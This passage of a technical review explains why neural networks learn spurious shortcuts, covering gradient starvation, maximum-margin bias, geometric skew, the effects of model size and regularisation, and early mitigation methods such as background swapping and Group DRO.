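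4λ(1 − λ)

times what it would be without the spurious correlation. This agrees with the XOR calculation, since 2λ(1 − λ) is that fraction of the initial push of ½. With 10% exceptions the core feature learns at 36% of its normal speed, and with 1% exceptions at about 4%.

The complexity of the spurious feature, which the formula leaves out, affects how early the slowdown begins. Qiu and colleagues showed that when both features are products of bits, the initial gradient for a product shrinks by a factor of about √n for each extra bit in it, where n is the total number of bits. A product of four bits therefore starts with a gradient about n³ times as large as that of a product of ten, apart from a factor for the strength of the correlation. The network learns the shorter product early, so it learns most of the longer one at the reduced speed.

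Researchers counted how many epochs (rounds of training) a two-layer network needed before its answers reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning considerably. When training data were limited, slower learning also meant lower final accuracy.

The delay changed little with correlation strength up to a threshold, then rose steeply. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a spurious feature gets the larger initial gradient only if its correlation with the label is strong enough, and because units that have learned a strong shortcut are hard to retrain. The factor 4λ(1 − λ) probably also contributes, since it is still 0.84 when 30% of examples are exceptions but falls almost in proportion to λ when exceptions are rare.

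### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this loss of gradient. In its example, one feature appears in every input of a class and another in only some of them. As the network learns the first feature, the updates for the second become much smaller.

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, even though its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser, and standard methods for preventing overfitting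 did not restore the curved boundary.

Their formal definition compares fully trained models. Suppose a feature has strength s, measured by how much of the network's possible variation on the training examples lies in its direction, and let z be the trained network's response to a feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz2/d(s1²) < 0,

which means that making feature 1 stronger would leave the network with a weaker response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens for two features when feature 1 is the stronger one and the same examples contain some of both. If each feature had its own separate examples, learning one would not reduce the gradient for the other.

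The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which treats a very wide network as linear in its parameters, and assumes that the features overlap only slightly. It also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that gives training a definite end point. The result therefore describes a lasting imbalance, whereas the XOR analysis with constant λ describes a delay.

Their experiments on images are less conclusive about the cause. In one, a network had to decide whether a coloured digit was at least 5. Because of noise in the labels, the digit's shape gave the right answer 75% of the time, while its colour was right 80% to 90% of the time in training and only 10% in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained and tested on grey digits. But colour was the better guide in training, so even a network that had learned both features perfectly should have followed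 colour when they disagreed. The low score is therefore not clear evidence that learning colour reduced the gradient for learning shape.

Photographs of faces make a better test because the label is the core feature, hair colour. Blond men were only 0.85% of the training images. A standard ResNet-50 averaged 94.6% accuracy but only 40.4% on its worst group. Adding a penalty on large outputs, tuned separately for blond and dark hair, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%. The images therefore contained useful evidence that ordinary training had ignored, as gradient starvation predicts.

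Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position, so a network can find the move just by reading the arrows. They argue that the problem is the network's failure to learn chess as well, and that learning the arrows is harmless in itself. They also point out that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features may protect a network from fitting noise if the strongest features remain reliable.

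### Shortcuts without starvation

Gradient starvation cannot explain every shortcut. A very wide network trained with squared-error loss learns a set of separate patterns, each at its own speed, and learning one does not reduce the gradient for the others. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* shows that such a network can still favour the shortcut.

The neural tangent kernel describes how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Its eigenfunctions are the patterns that the network learns independently, and each has an eigenvalue κ that determines how fast the network learns it. After time t, the share of the pattern still to be learned is e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate. A pattern with one-tenth the eigenvalue of another takes ten times as long to learn.

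The analysis applies this to linear networks and data that form clusters. Suppose cluster k contains a share π of the examples, its centre lies at distance 1 from the origin, and the centres of different clusters are at right angles. If v is the average variance within clusters, the pattern for cluster k has eigenvalue and final weight

κ = π + v, and final weight = π/(π + v).

Larger clusters have larger values of both. When most examples contain the shortcut, its clusters are the large ones, so the network learns them sooner and relies on them more after training converges. But the variance affects these two advantages in opposite ways. The table compares a cluster with 95% of the examples and one with 5%.

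| Variance within clusters | Ratio of learning speeds | Final weight, large cluster | Final weight, small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

With tight clusters, the network learns the large cluster's pattern much faster but ends up using both patterns almost equally. With spread-out clusters, it learns both at similar speeds but ends up using one about ten times as much as the other. A large early lead is therefore a poor predictor of a network's final reliance on a feature.

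This may help to explain why Li and colleagues found that adding random noise to images of coloured digits made a network rely more on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. They also found that smaller batches made the network rely less on colour. Their theory predicts that training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the core feature. The XOR theorem requires very large batches, so it does not test this effect.

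Experiments on realistic networks support the kernel account less strongly than the mathematics does. With a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and faces, the kernel's leading eigenfunctions matched "shortcut labels" better than the true labels. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images, so some agreement was expected. In a cleaner test with a planted shortcut, enlarging a patch in the corner of digit images from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels made the patch's label match the leading eigenfunctions more closely.

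### Which feature leads at the start

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a simple condition for the shortcut's early lead. Their "spiked" model reduces the kernel to two patterns, one for the core feature with strength βc and one for the spurious feature with strength βs. At the start, every example pushes equally hard. All of them push the core feature in the right direction, so its initial speed is βc/2. For the spurious feature, the minority examples cancel part of the majority's push, and the speed is βs(1 − 2λ)/2. The spurious feature therefore leads if and only if

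βs(1 − 2λ) > βc.

The factor 1 − 2λ is the majority's share of the examples minus the minority's. With 5% exceptions, the spurious feature leads if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. With 25% exceptions, it must be more than twice as strong, and with 40% exceptions, more than five times as strong.

When the condition holds, the network at first gets worse on the minority examples while it improves on the majority. A version of the model in which feature strengths vary between examples allows exceptions. For instance, the network might correctly classify a waterbird on land from the start if the bird is very distinctive and the background is not.

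Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, reached a similar condition for a two-layer network with squared-error loss. Early in training, a spurious feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared size times its correlation with the label. They also bounded what the core feature can contribute after this stage. If the minority group is a vanishing share of the data, the core feature's contribution on majority examples is at most about

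√2 × (noise in the spurious feature) / (noise in the core feature),

with noise measured relative to each feature's size. If the spurious feature is ten times less noisy, the bound is about 0.14, on a scale where the correct output is 1. A shortcut can thus have an advantage because it varies less from one example to the next, even if both features are equally simple in other respects.

### Does the network always learn the shortcut first?

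Many methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts assume that a network learns the spurious feature first and the core feature later, and several experiments fit this description. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on bird photographs and tested it on the birds and backgrounds separately. For landbirds photographed on land, its response to the background settled much faster than its response to the bird. When Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits, colour almost completely determined its output for the first two epochs. Li and colleagues also found that colour dominated early and the digit later.

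*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a similar separation in a simplified model of grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The weight on the core feature is proportional to a product of two trained parameters. After a short, fast phase, this weight follows a roughly logistic curve, growing slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off.

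Qiu and colleagues found a counterexample using "staircase" functions, which return the sign of a sum such as x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. Networks learn the terms of such a sum in order, because each one makes the next easier to find. In their experiment, the core feature was a staircase of 14 bits and the spurious feature was a staircase of 7 other bits, and the two agreed on 90% of the examples. Both staircases begin with a single bit, so the network learned the first steps of both at the same time. As a result, methods that find minority examples from the mistakes a network makes early in training did badly. Of the examples in either the selected set or the true minority group, fewer than half were in both.

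Even in the XOR model, both features grow from the start, and the phases describe only which one dominates. The assumption is safest when no part of the core feature is easy to learn first and the shortcut is much simpler, as with digit shape and colour. Qiu and colleagues found that popular benchmarks have this property, so success on them is weak evidence of success on tasks where the two features are closer in complexity.

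### Separate units for the two features

When a network learns both features, it often uses different hidden units for each. Qiu and colleagues found that units with large weights on the spurious bits kept those weights, while other units gradually gained large weights on the core bits. In image networks, where individual weights are harder to interpret, they retrained the last layer twice, once to predict each feature. Very few units had large weights both times. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in their simulations, with more units used for the XOR as λ increased.

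ReLU units make this division likely. If a unit's weight on x3 is larger than all its other weights combined, x3 alone determines whether the unit is active. When active, the unit is a linear function of x1 and x2, and on average, training does not push a linear function towards an XOR. Qiu and colleagues proved a version of this for their networks. A unit dominated by the shortcut therefore cannot switch to the core feature, and a small network might not have enough other units to learn it.

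Nobody has proved that ordinary training must divide a network into two subnetworks. Fazla and Hashemi assume the division from the beginning, and Li and colleagues assume it has appeared early in training. Their results therefore explain how the subnetworks grow once they exist, but not why they form.

Networks also tend to keep the shortcut after they have learned the core feature. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the spurious units faded when the two features agreed on only about 60% of the examples, but persisted when the correlation was strong, even with a penalty on the weights. Their formula for the loss shows why. Suppose the core units contribute an output of size c in the right direction, and the spurious units contribute s, which helps on the majority and hurts on the minority. The average loss is then

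(1 − λ)·log(1 + e^(−(c + s))) + λ·log(1 + e^(−(c − s))).

At c = 0, the best value of s is γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ), as before. As c grows, the best s falls, but only to half of γ*. (Qiu and colleagues write that it falls to zero, which does not follow from the formula.) When 10% of the examples are exceptions, s falls from about 2.2 to 1.1. The network can then classify every minority example correctly, but with less confidence than it has on the majority. If the core feature is faint or partly hidden in a new input, so that c drops below 1.1, the shortcut determines the answer again.

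## Fitting the exceptions: margin, memorisation and model size

A model can keep a shortcut and memorise the exceptions to it instead of learning the core feature, as in the three-bit example with added noise bits. This is common. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that image classifiers trained in the ordinary way often classified every minority training example correctly but did consistently badly on minority examples in the validation and test data.

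Memorising examples one by one can require smaller weights than learning the core feature, and gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights.

### The maximum-margin solution

A linear classifier computes w·x, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and uses the sign of that sum to predict the class. A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Doubling those weights changes none of the predictions but lowers the logistic loss, so no finite weights minimise the loss. During training the weights grow without limit, and only their direction affects the predictions.

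In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, which is the w that solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and yᵢ is the label. The closest example lies at distance 1/‖w‖ from the decision boundary, so the smallest weights give the widest margin.

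This happens because the examples closest to the boundary eventually determine almost all of the change in the weights. An example with a large output m in the right direction affects the weights with a strength of about e^(−m). If the closest example has m = 5 and another has m = 10, the closest has about 150 times as much effect. Once the weights have doubled, the outputs are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000.

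The convergence is very slow. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the error in the direction is still of order 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent and that an optimiser such as Adam can reach a different solution. However, *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites later proofs that Adam has a similar bias.

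*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this result with linear regression, where gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, as it does in random-features models. *Position* (2026) describes Lyu and Li's extension of the result to deep networks whose output scales as a power of their weights. In Lyu and Li's experiments on digits and photographs, margins kept growing after training error had reached zero.

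### A hundred examples with five exceptions

A small linear example shows why memorising the exceptions can require smaller weights than using the core feature. Each of 100 training examples has a core coordinate equal to 0.1 times its label, so the core feature is weak but always correct. A shortcut coordinate equals the label in 95 examples and its negative in the other five. Each example also has a private coordinate, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all others.

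To fit everything with the core coordinate alone, the classifier needs a weight of 10 on it, and the squared weights sum to 100. It can instead put a weight of 1 on the shortcut. Each of the five exceptions then gets an output of 1 with the wrong sign, which a private weight of size 2 corrects. The squared weights now sum to 1 + 5 × 4 = 21.

The maximum-margin solution is a mixture with a sum of about 16.5. The table shows how much the core and shortcut coordinates contribute to the output for different numbers of exceptions. A new example has no private coordinate that the classifier has seen, so the output toward the correct label is the core contribution plus the shortcut contribution for the majority, and the core contribution minus the shortcut contribution for the minority.

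| Exceptions among 100 | Core | Shortcut | New majority example | New minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.97 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.91 | −0.58 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.85 | −0.31 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In every row the classifier gets all 100 training examples right. With five or ten exceptions, it still gets every new minority example wrong.

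The result depends on how easy the examples are to tell apart. If the private coordinates are 0.1 instead of 1, memorising an example takes ten times as much weight on its private coordinate. With five exceptions, the core coordinate then contributes 0.95 and the shortcut only 0.04.

### Geometric skew

Without any private details, the maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut completely. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) reduced the problem of cows on grass and camels on sand to four points in a plane, with one coordinate for the animal and one for the background. However rare the cows on sand are, the boundary with the widest margin uses only the animal. They asked why classifiers trained on real images still use the background, even when the animal's shape always reveals the label.

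Nagarajan and colleagues found the missing factor in the core features of real data. They passed images of handwritten digits through a layer of random ReLU units and fitted a maximum-margin classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The more images the classifier had to fit, the larger its weights became. They observed this but did not prove it, and they suspect it happens because larger samples include rarer and harder images.

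The shortcut has an advantage because fitting more examples without it takes larger weights. Let w_all be the smallest weights that fit the whole dataset without the shortcut, and w_min the smallest that fit only the exceptions. Because the exceptions are few, w_min is much smaller than w_all. This gap is called geometric skew. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and weights close to w_min for the exceptions.

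The example with private coordinates has the same property. Fitting n examples without the shortcut requires weights whose squares sum to 100n/(100 + n), which is 50 for all 100 examples but only 4.8 for the five exceptions. Doubling the weights for the exceptions so that they override the shortcut multiplies 4.8 by four, and the shortcut itself adds 1. The total is about 20, compared with 50 without the shortcut.

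For a shortcut coordinate of ±1, they proved that its weight w_sp in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√R ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/R − 1, where R = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖.

As exceptions become rare, R approaches 0 and the shortcut's weight rises to at least about 1, which is enough to flip the answer for an example whose margin was 1. When R is close to 1, the weight is close to 0. The lower bound is informative only when R is below 1/4. In the example with five exceptions, R is 0.31, so the bound gives no guarantee, although the shortcut's weight is 0.74.

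The theorem assumes a linear classifier, a two-valued shortcut and core features that are always sufficient. Nagarajan and colleagues argue more informally that the same geometry affects deep networks. When they added a coloured line to photographs, and the colour matched the class only in training, a ResNet's test accuracy fell by at least 10 points.

Even without geometric skew, a classifier can rely on a shortcut because training stops too early. In the four-point dataset with both coordinates ±1, suppose the shortcut is right with probability p. Under an exponential loss, the shortcut's weight soon settles near ½·log(p/(1 − p)), while the core weight grows only as log t, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. With p = 0.95, the shortcut's weight is still about 24% of the core weight at t = 1,000 and 11% at t = 1,000,000.

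Nagarajan and colleagues call this statistical skew. They isolated it in neural networks by copying the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copies don't change the maximum-margin solution, because they add no new constraints. Networks trained on the data with copies still relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced data.

### Why larger models can do worse on the minority

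If errors on the minority group count heavily enough, a model with too few parameters to memorise the exceptions has to learn a rule that works for both the minority and the majority. A larger model can memorise the exceptions instead. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes with a reweighted loss that gave every group the same total weight. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA faces (where the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender), Waterbirds photographs and synthetic data.

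| Data | Best small model, some training errors | Large models, no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |
| Synthetic | 71.5% | about 45% |

Average accuracy improved with size in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the models that did worst on the minority. Without reweighting, models of every size had poor worst-group accuracy.

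Sagawa and colleagues used synthetic data to vary the causes separately. Each of the 3,000 examples had 100 noisy core coordinates and 100 noisy spurious ones. Larger models did worse on the minority group only if the majority group was large enough and the spurious coordinates were informative enough compared with the core ones. When the groups were the same size, or when the spurious coordinates contained only noise, large models did better than all the small ones.

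They explain this by counting how many examples the model has to memorise. A model that uses the shortcut must memorise the exceptions. A model that uses a noisy core feature must memorise every example, in either group, for which the noise hides the label. In a linear version with one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and many noise coordinates, they proved that the sum of squared weights is

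at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of exceptions, using the shortcut;

at least a multiple of the total number of examples, using the core feature.

If exceptions are rare, using the shortcut requires smaller weights. The maximum-margin classifier then provably misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group, while a reweighted classifier without noise coordinates misclassifies less than a quarter. The theorem assumes extreme data, with at most one exception in 2,001 examples, so it supports the explanation but doesn't establish how large the effect is on real images.

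The core feature in this proof is noisy, so even an ideal classifier would partly rely on the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues cover the case in which the core feature is always right. Together, the two results show that a noisy core feature makes a model more likely to memorise the minority examples, but that this can also happen when the core feature is perfect.

### Discarding majority examples

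Copying a training example has no effect on the maximum-margin solution, because the constraint yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 is the same whether the example counts once or a hundred times. Reweighting fails in large models for the same reason. Once a model can separate the data, the weights on the examples affect how it approaches the solution but not which solution it reaches.

Removing examples does change the constraints. Sagawa and colleagues discarded training examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest one, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. When trained on this reduced data, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large model trained on the 3.4% had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the best small model trained on all the data with reweighting. The two models had almost equal average accuracy.

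In the example with 100 inputs, keeping the five exceptions and only five majority examples makes the shortcut's weight exactly zero. The output on any new example is then in the right direction but only about 0.09 in size, because training on ten examples puts only a small weight on a faint core feature. The method removes the shortcut's advantage by discarding some of the evidence for the core feature.

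Balancing the classes instead of the groups has similar effects and doesn't require labels for the spurious feature. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models until they fitted the data closely. On the two datasets with the most unequal classes, sampling the rarer class more often or giving it more weight made worst-group accuracy collapse as training continued. They think the models overfitted the few minority examples in the rarer class after training on them repeatedly.

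Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse but could cause other harm. On Waterbirds, it removed more than two-thirds of the landbirds, which shrank the already scarce group of landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, the scarce group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so none of them were discarded and accuracy rose.

### When every close fit fails

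These arguments all concern the maximum-margin solution. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that, in some situations, a learner that fits every training example cannot succeed by choosing a different solution.

Their inputs have d coordinates. Given the label y, an input comes from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² in every coordinate and centre

y·μc + y·θ·μs.

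The core direction μc is the same in every environment. The spurious direction μs is at right angles to it, and θ, a number from −1 to 1, determines how the spurious signal relates to the label. The learner receives N1 examples from an environment with θ1 = 1 and N2 from an environment with another value, θ2, and knows which environment each example came from. Its robust error is its highest error rate over all θ from −1 to 1. The learner separates the data with normalised margin γ if y(w·x)/‖w‖ is greater than γσ√d for every training example.

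Let N = N1 + N2. The theorem requires both samples to have more than 65 examples, with

γ ≤ 1/(4√N) and θ2 > −N1γ/√(288·N2).

For any target error ε above zero, there are then signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d > N for which each of these statements holds with probability at least 99%:

- A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier with robust error below ε.
- The average of label times input, used as w, separates the data with a normalised margin above 1/(4√N).
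- If μc and μs point in random directions, any classifier that a learner computes from the data, and that separates them with normalised margin γ, has a robust error of at least 1/2.

(The guarantee for the two-stage algorithm also needs the environments to differ. In its simplest form, it assumes that θ1 and θ2 are more than 0.1 apart.)

If ε is small enough, the robust classifier w = μc separates the training set with high probability. The learner cannot find it because there are far more dimensions than examples. Any part of w outside the span of the training inputs is a guess, and in so many dimensions a guess is almost orthogonal to μc. The useful part of w must therefore be a weighted sum of the training inputs. Wald and colleagues show that for such a sum to reach the margin on every example, it must put enough weight on inputs from the first environment to make w·μs at least as large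 as w·μc. For some negative θ the two signals cancel, and the classifier does no better than chance. Other separators have margins at least as large as μc's, and nothing in the data reliably distinguishes μc from them.

The two-stage algorithm avoids the problem by giving up the perfect fit. It computes one classifier for each environment from half of the data. It then uses the other half to choose only two numbers, the weights for combining these classifiers, so that the average output on positive examples is the same in both environments. With unlimited data, this constraint makes the spurious signals cancel. If θ1 = 1 and θ2 = 0.5, for example, the weights are −0.5 and 1, which removes μs and leaves half of μc.

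The result is more general than the earlier ones because it covers every learning rule that reaches the margin, including rules that use information about the environments. However, it proves only that harmful settings exist, and it restricts θ2. With N1 = 800 and N2 = 100, the largest permitted γ is 1/120, and the theorem covers only values of θ2 above about −0.04, so it does not apply if the second environment reverses the spurious signal more strongly. It covers every θ2 only if the first sample is more than about 4,600 times as large as the second.

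The proof also applies only to linear classifiers. Wald and colleagues expect similar results for non-linear ones, since any reasonable method should succeed in such a simple setting, but leave the proof to future work. Their simulations support the mechanism. Five published methods for ignoring environment-specific features beat ordinary training in low dimensions, but lost their advantage once there were enough dimensions to fit the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalise error rates between backgrounds stopped working at about the same point. When used with the two-stage method, the penalty still reduced the difference in error rates by about 20% on average.

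### Equal margins instead of large ones

Puli and colleagues argue that overparameterisation is not the root cause of shortcut learning. In their main experiment, a linear classifier with only 300 weights learned from 1,000 examples. One input coordinate was the label itself, another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, the classifier's accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 rounds of training.

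Their proof shows that a classifier can memorise a few exceptions even when it has fewer weights than examples. To memorise an exception, the classifier adds a multiple of that example's noise pattern to its weights. With 300 noise coordinates, this raises the output for the exception by about 300 units and typically changes the output for any other example by only about 17. If the shortcut coordinate is large enough and the exceptions are few enough, the maximum-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature, and the classifier does worse than chance on new minority examples. For a fixed ratio of weights to examples, however, the proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink slowly as the dataset grows.

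Puli and colleagues object that in Sagawa's and Wald's models the shortcut adds information even when the core feature is known, so an ideal classifier would use it. The objection is fair for Sagawa's proof but weaker for Wald's, where a classifier using only the core direction can be right almost every time.

They blame the preference for large margins, which lets margins differ between examples as long as the smallest is large. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. They prove that in their setting, with more examples than weights, any classifier with exactly equal margins must put zero weight on the shortcut and on the noise.

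To encourage equal margins, they designed losses that fall as the output in the right direction grows, but rise again beyond a threshold. One of them replaces the output m in the logistic loss with

m·(1 − 1/(1 + e^(−m/T))),

where T is a chosen constant. The loss is lowest at m ≈ 1.28T. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the value of the whole expression at that point.) Another simply penalises the square of the output, as Pezeshki and colleagues had done to counter gradient starvation.

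They tested four such losses on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which a model can use mentions of demographic groups as a shortcut for predicting toxicity. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs, with the range across the four losses.

| Training | Group labels available for tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
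| Ordinary | yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Equal-margin losses | yes | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Ordinary | no | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Equal-margin losses | no | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The improvement is consistent, but it doesn't establish the cause. These networks were overparameterised, so equal margins don't determine the solution. In the example with 100 inputs and private coordinates, all the training examples have a margin of exactly 1 and the classifier still relies on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that a learner must then choose among many equal-margin solutions, and they use a penalty on large weights to select one. The theory of gradient starvation also predicts a benefit from penalising large outputs, so the success of an output penalty is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

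### Regularisation and accuracy on familiar data

Squared-error loss is lowest when each output equals its label, which means a margin of 1 on every example. A model trained with this loss on more examples than it has weights should therefore ignore the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, confirmed that linear regression ignores it on average, even with noisy labels, unless the designer adds a regularisation penalty λ‖w‖² to keep the weights small.

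A moderate penalty creates reliance on the shortcut because splitting a weight between two correlated features reduces the sum of squares. Suppose one core and one spurious feature have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the correct weights are 1 and 0. With unlimited data, the spurious weight is

0.9λ/((1 + λ)² − 0.81).

At λ = 0.1, the weights are about 0.73 on the core feature and 0.23 on the spurious one. A very strong penalty shrinks both towards zero.

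Some regularisation usually improves accuracy on data like the training set, because it reduces the effect of noise. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data and uncorrelated core coordinates of equal variance, the penalty λ that minimises the test loss lies in a range where the model relies on the spurious feature and would rely on it more if λ increased. Tuning λ on ordinary held-out data therefore leaves some reliance on the shortcut.

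They also connect this to model size, because a very wide random-features model behaves like linear regression with an additional penalty, even if the designer sets λ to zero. The penalty depends on the non-linear function in the units. In their experiment, it was about 0.05 for tanh and about 0.005 for a nearly linear function, and the model with the nearly linear function relied on the spurious feature hardly at all.

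Stronger regularisation did improve the worst-group accuracy of large models in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, but their loss gave extra weight to minority examples, and regularisation made those examples harder to memorise. The regression analysis has no reweighting, so a penalty has no such benefit there. Whether regularisation helps depends on whether the training loss already penalises errors on the minority heavily.

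### Later evidence on scale

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image and language models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. When they balanced the classes with a suitable method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted the training data perfectly and up to 40 points among those that did not. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept rising well beyond the size at which models first fitted all the training data, but on CivilComments it fell slightly once models exceeded that size. When the classes were unbalanced or balanced with the wrong method, larger models did no better or did worse.

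These results limit where the earlier finding applies, but they do not contradict its explanation. Sagawa and colleagues had shown that larger models do better when the core features are informative enough. Pretraining may make them so, although LaBonte and colleagues did not establish why their datasets behaved differently.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), the largest survey so far, reports less favourable results. It tested 194 models that match images with text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The three tasks were ordinary image classification on ImageNet, CelebA with one spurious feature, and UrbanCars with two. In UrbanCars, the model must classify a car as an urban or country type, while both the background and a nearby object may suggest the wrong answer. The table shows rank correlations with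 accuracy on ImageNet and with worst-group accuracy on the other two tasks.

| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

They also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars it was better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average change of −4.2 points. Individual changes ranged from a gain of 35 points to a loss of 48, so the average is weak evidence that size does harm, though the comparisons are much better evidence that it doesn't reliably help. The correlation between accuracy and model size was 0.16 when both the background and the object suggested the wrong answer, compared with 0.52 when both suggested the right one.

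Training data quality also seemed to matter. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering. That claim is too strong because the averages also cover different model designs.

None of the 194 models was trained on the benchmark tasks, so they had no exceptions in those datasets to memorise. The survey therefore shows how much general pretraining protects a model from shortcuts, but does not directly test the argument about memorisation.

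## Methods for steering training away from a shortcut

When a shortcut fits every training example, nobody can tell from the training data alone which rule was intended. Any method that favours the intended rule must therefore use outside information, such as new examples, labels for the spurious feature, a record of where each example came from, or an assumption about what shortcuts are like.

Researchers compare most of these methods on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Each Waterbirds image shows a bird pasted onto a background of land or water. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, count 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, the background is unrelated to the type of bird. In CelebA, the label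 is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. Its test set has 9,767 women who are not blond but only 180 blond men, so errors on blond men barely affect average accuracy.

### Examples that break the correlation

The most direct remedy is to add examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the three-bit example, where the label is x1x2 and x3 always matches it in training, adding the input (+1, +1, −1) with its label +1 rules out "answer x3". But a learner might not switch to x1x2. The minimum-degree interpolator of the five examples is

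⅓(2x3 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 − x1x3 − x2x3).

The model gets the new example right, but the sign of its output still follows x3 on the three inputs it hasn't seen, so it gets all three wrong.

The choice of examples matters as well as their number. If the designer also adds (−1, −1, −1), the minimum-degree interpolator becomes x1x2. If the designer instead adds (+1, −1, +1), the interpolator equals x2 when x1 is +1 and x3 when x1 is −1, and is wrong on both remaining inputs.

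A large model can also memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut, which is why discarding majority examples can work when giving extra weight to the exceptions does not.

Roder and Schweighofer create many exceptions to the shortcut by pasting birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. They mark roughly where the bird is in 287 training images and train a small network to find the bird in the others. After each bird is cut out, a generative model fills the hole in the background, and the classifier trains on the recombined images. With a ResNet-50, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to more than 92%. Filling the holes with the image's average colour worked almost as well.

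Blending whole images together and altering their colours left worst-group accuracy at 74.3%. These changes don't use the bird's location, so the useful information was where the core feature is. A method that relies on location would be harder to apply to CelebA, where signs of gender are spread over the face.

### Group labels

If every training example has a group label, training can target the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang published in 2020, looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible. It works as follows:

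1. Give every group the same weight.
2. After each batch, multiply each group's weight by e^(η × the group's loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
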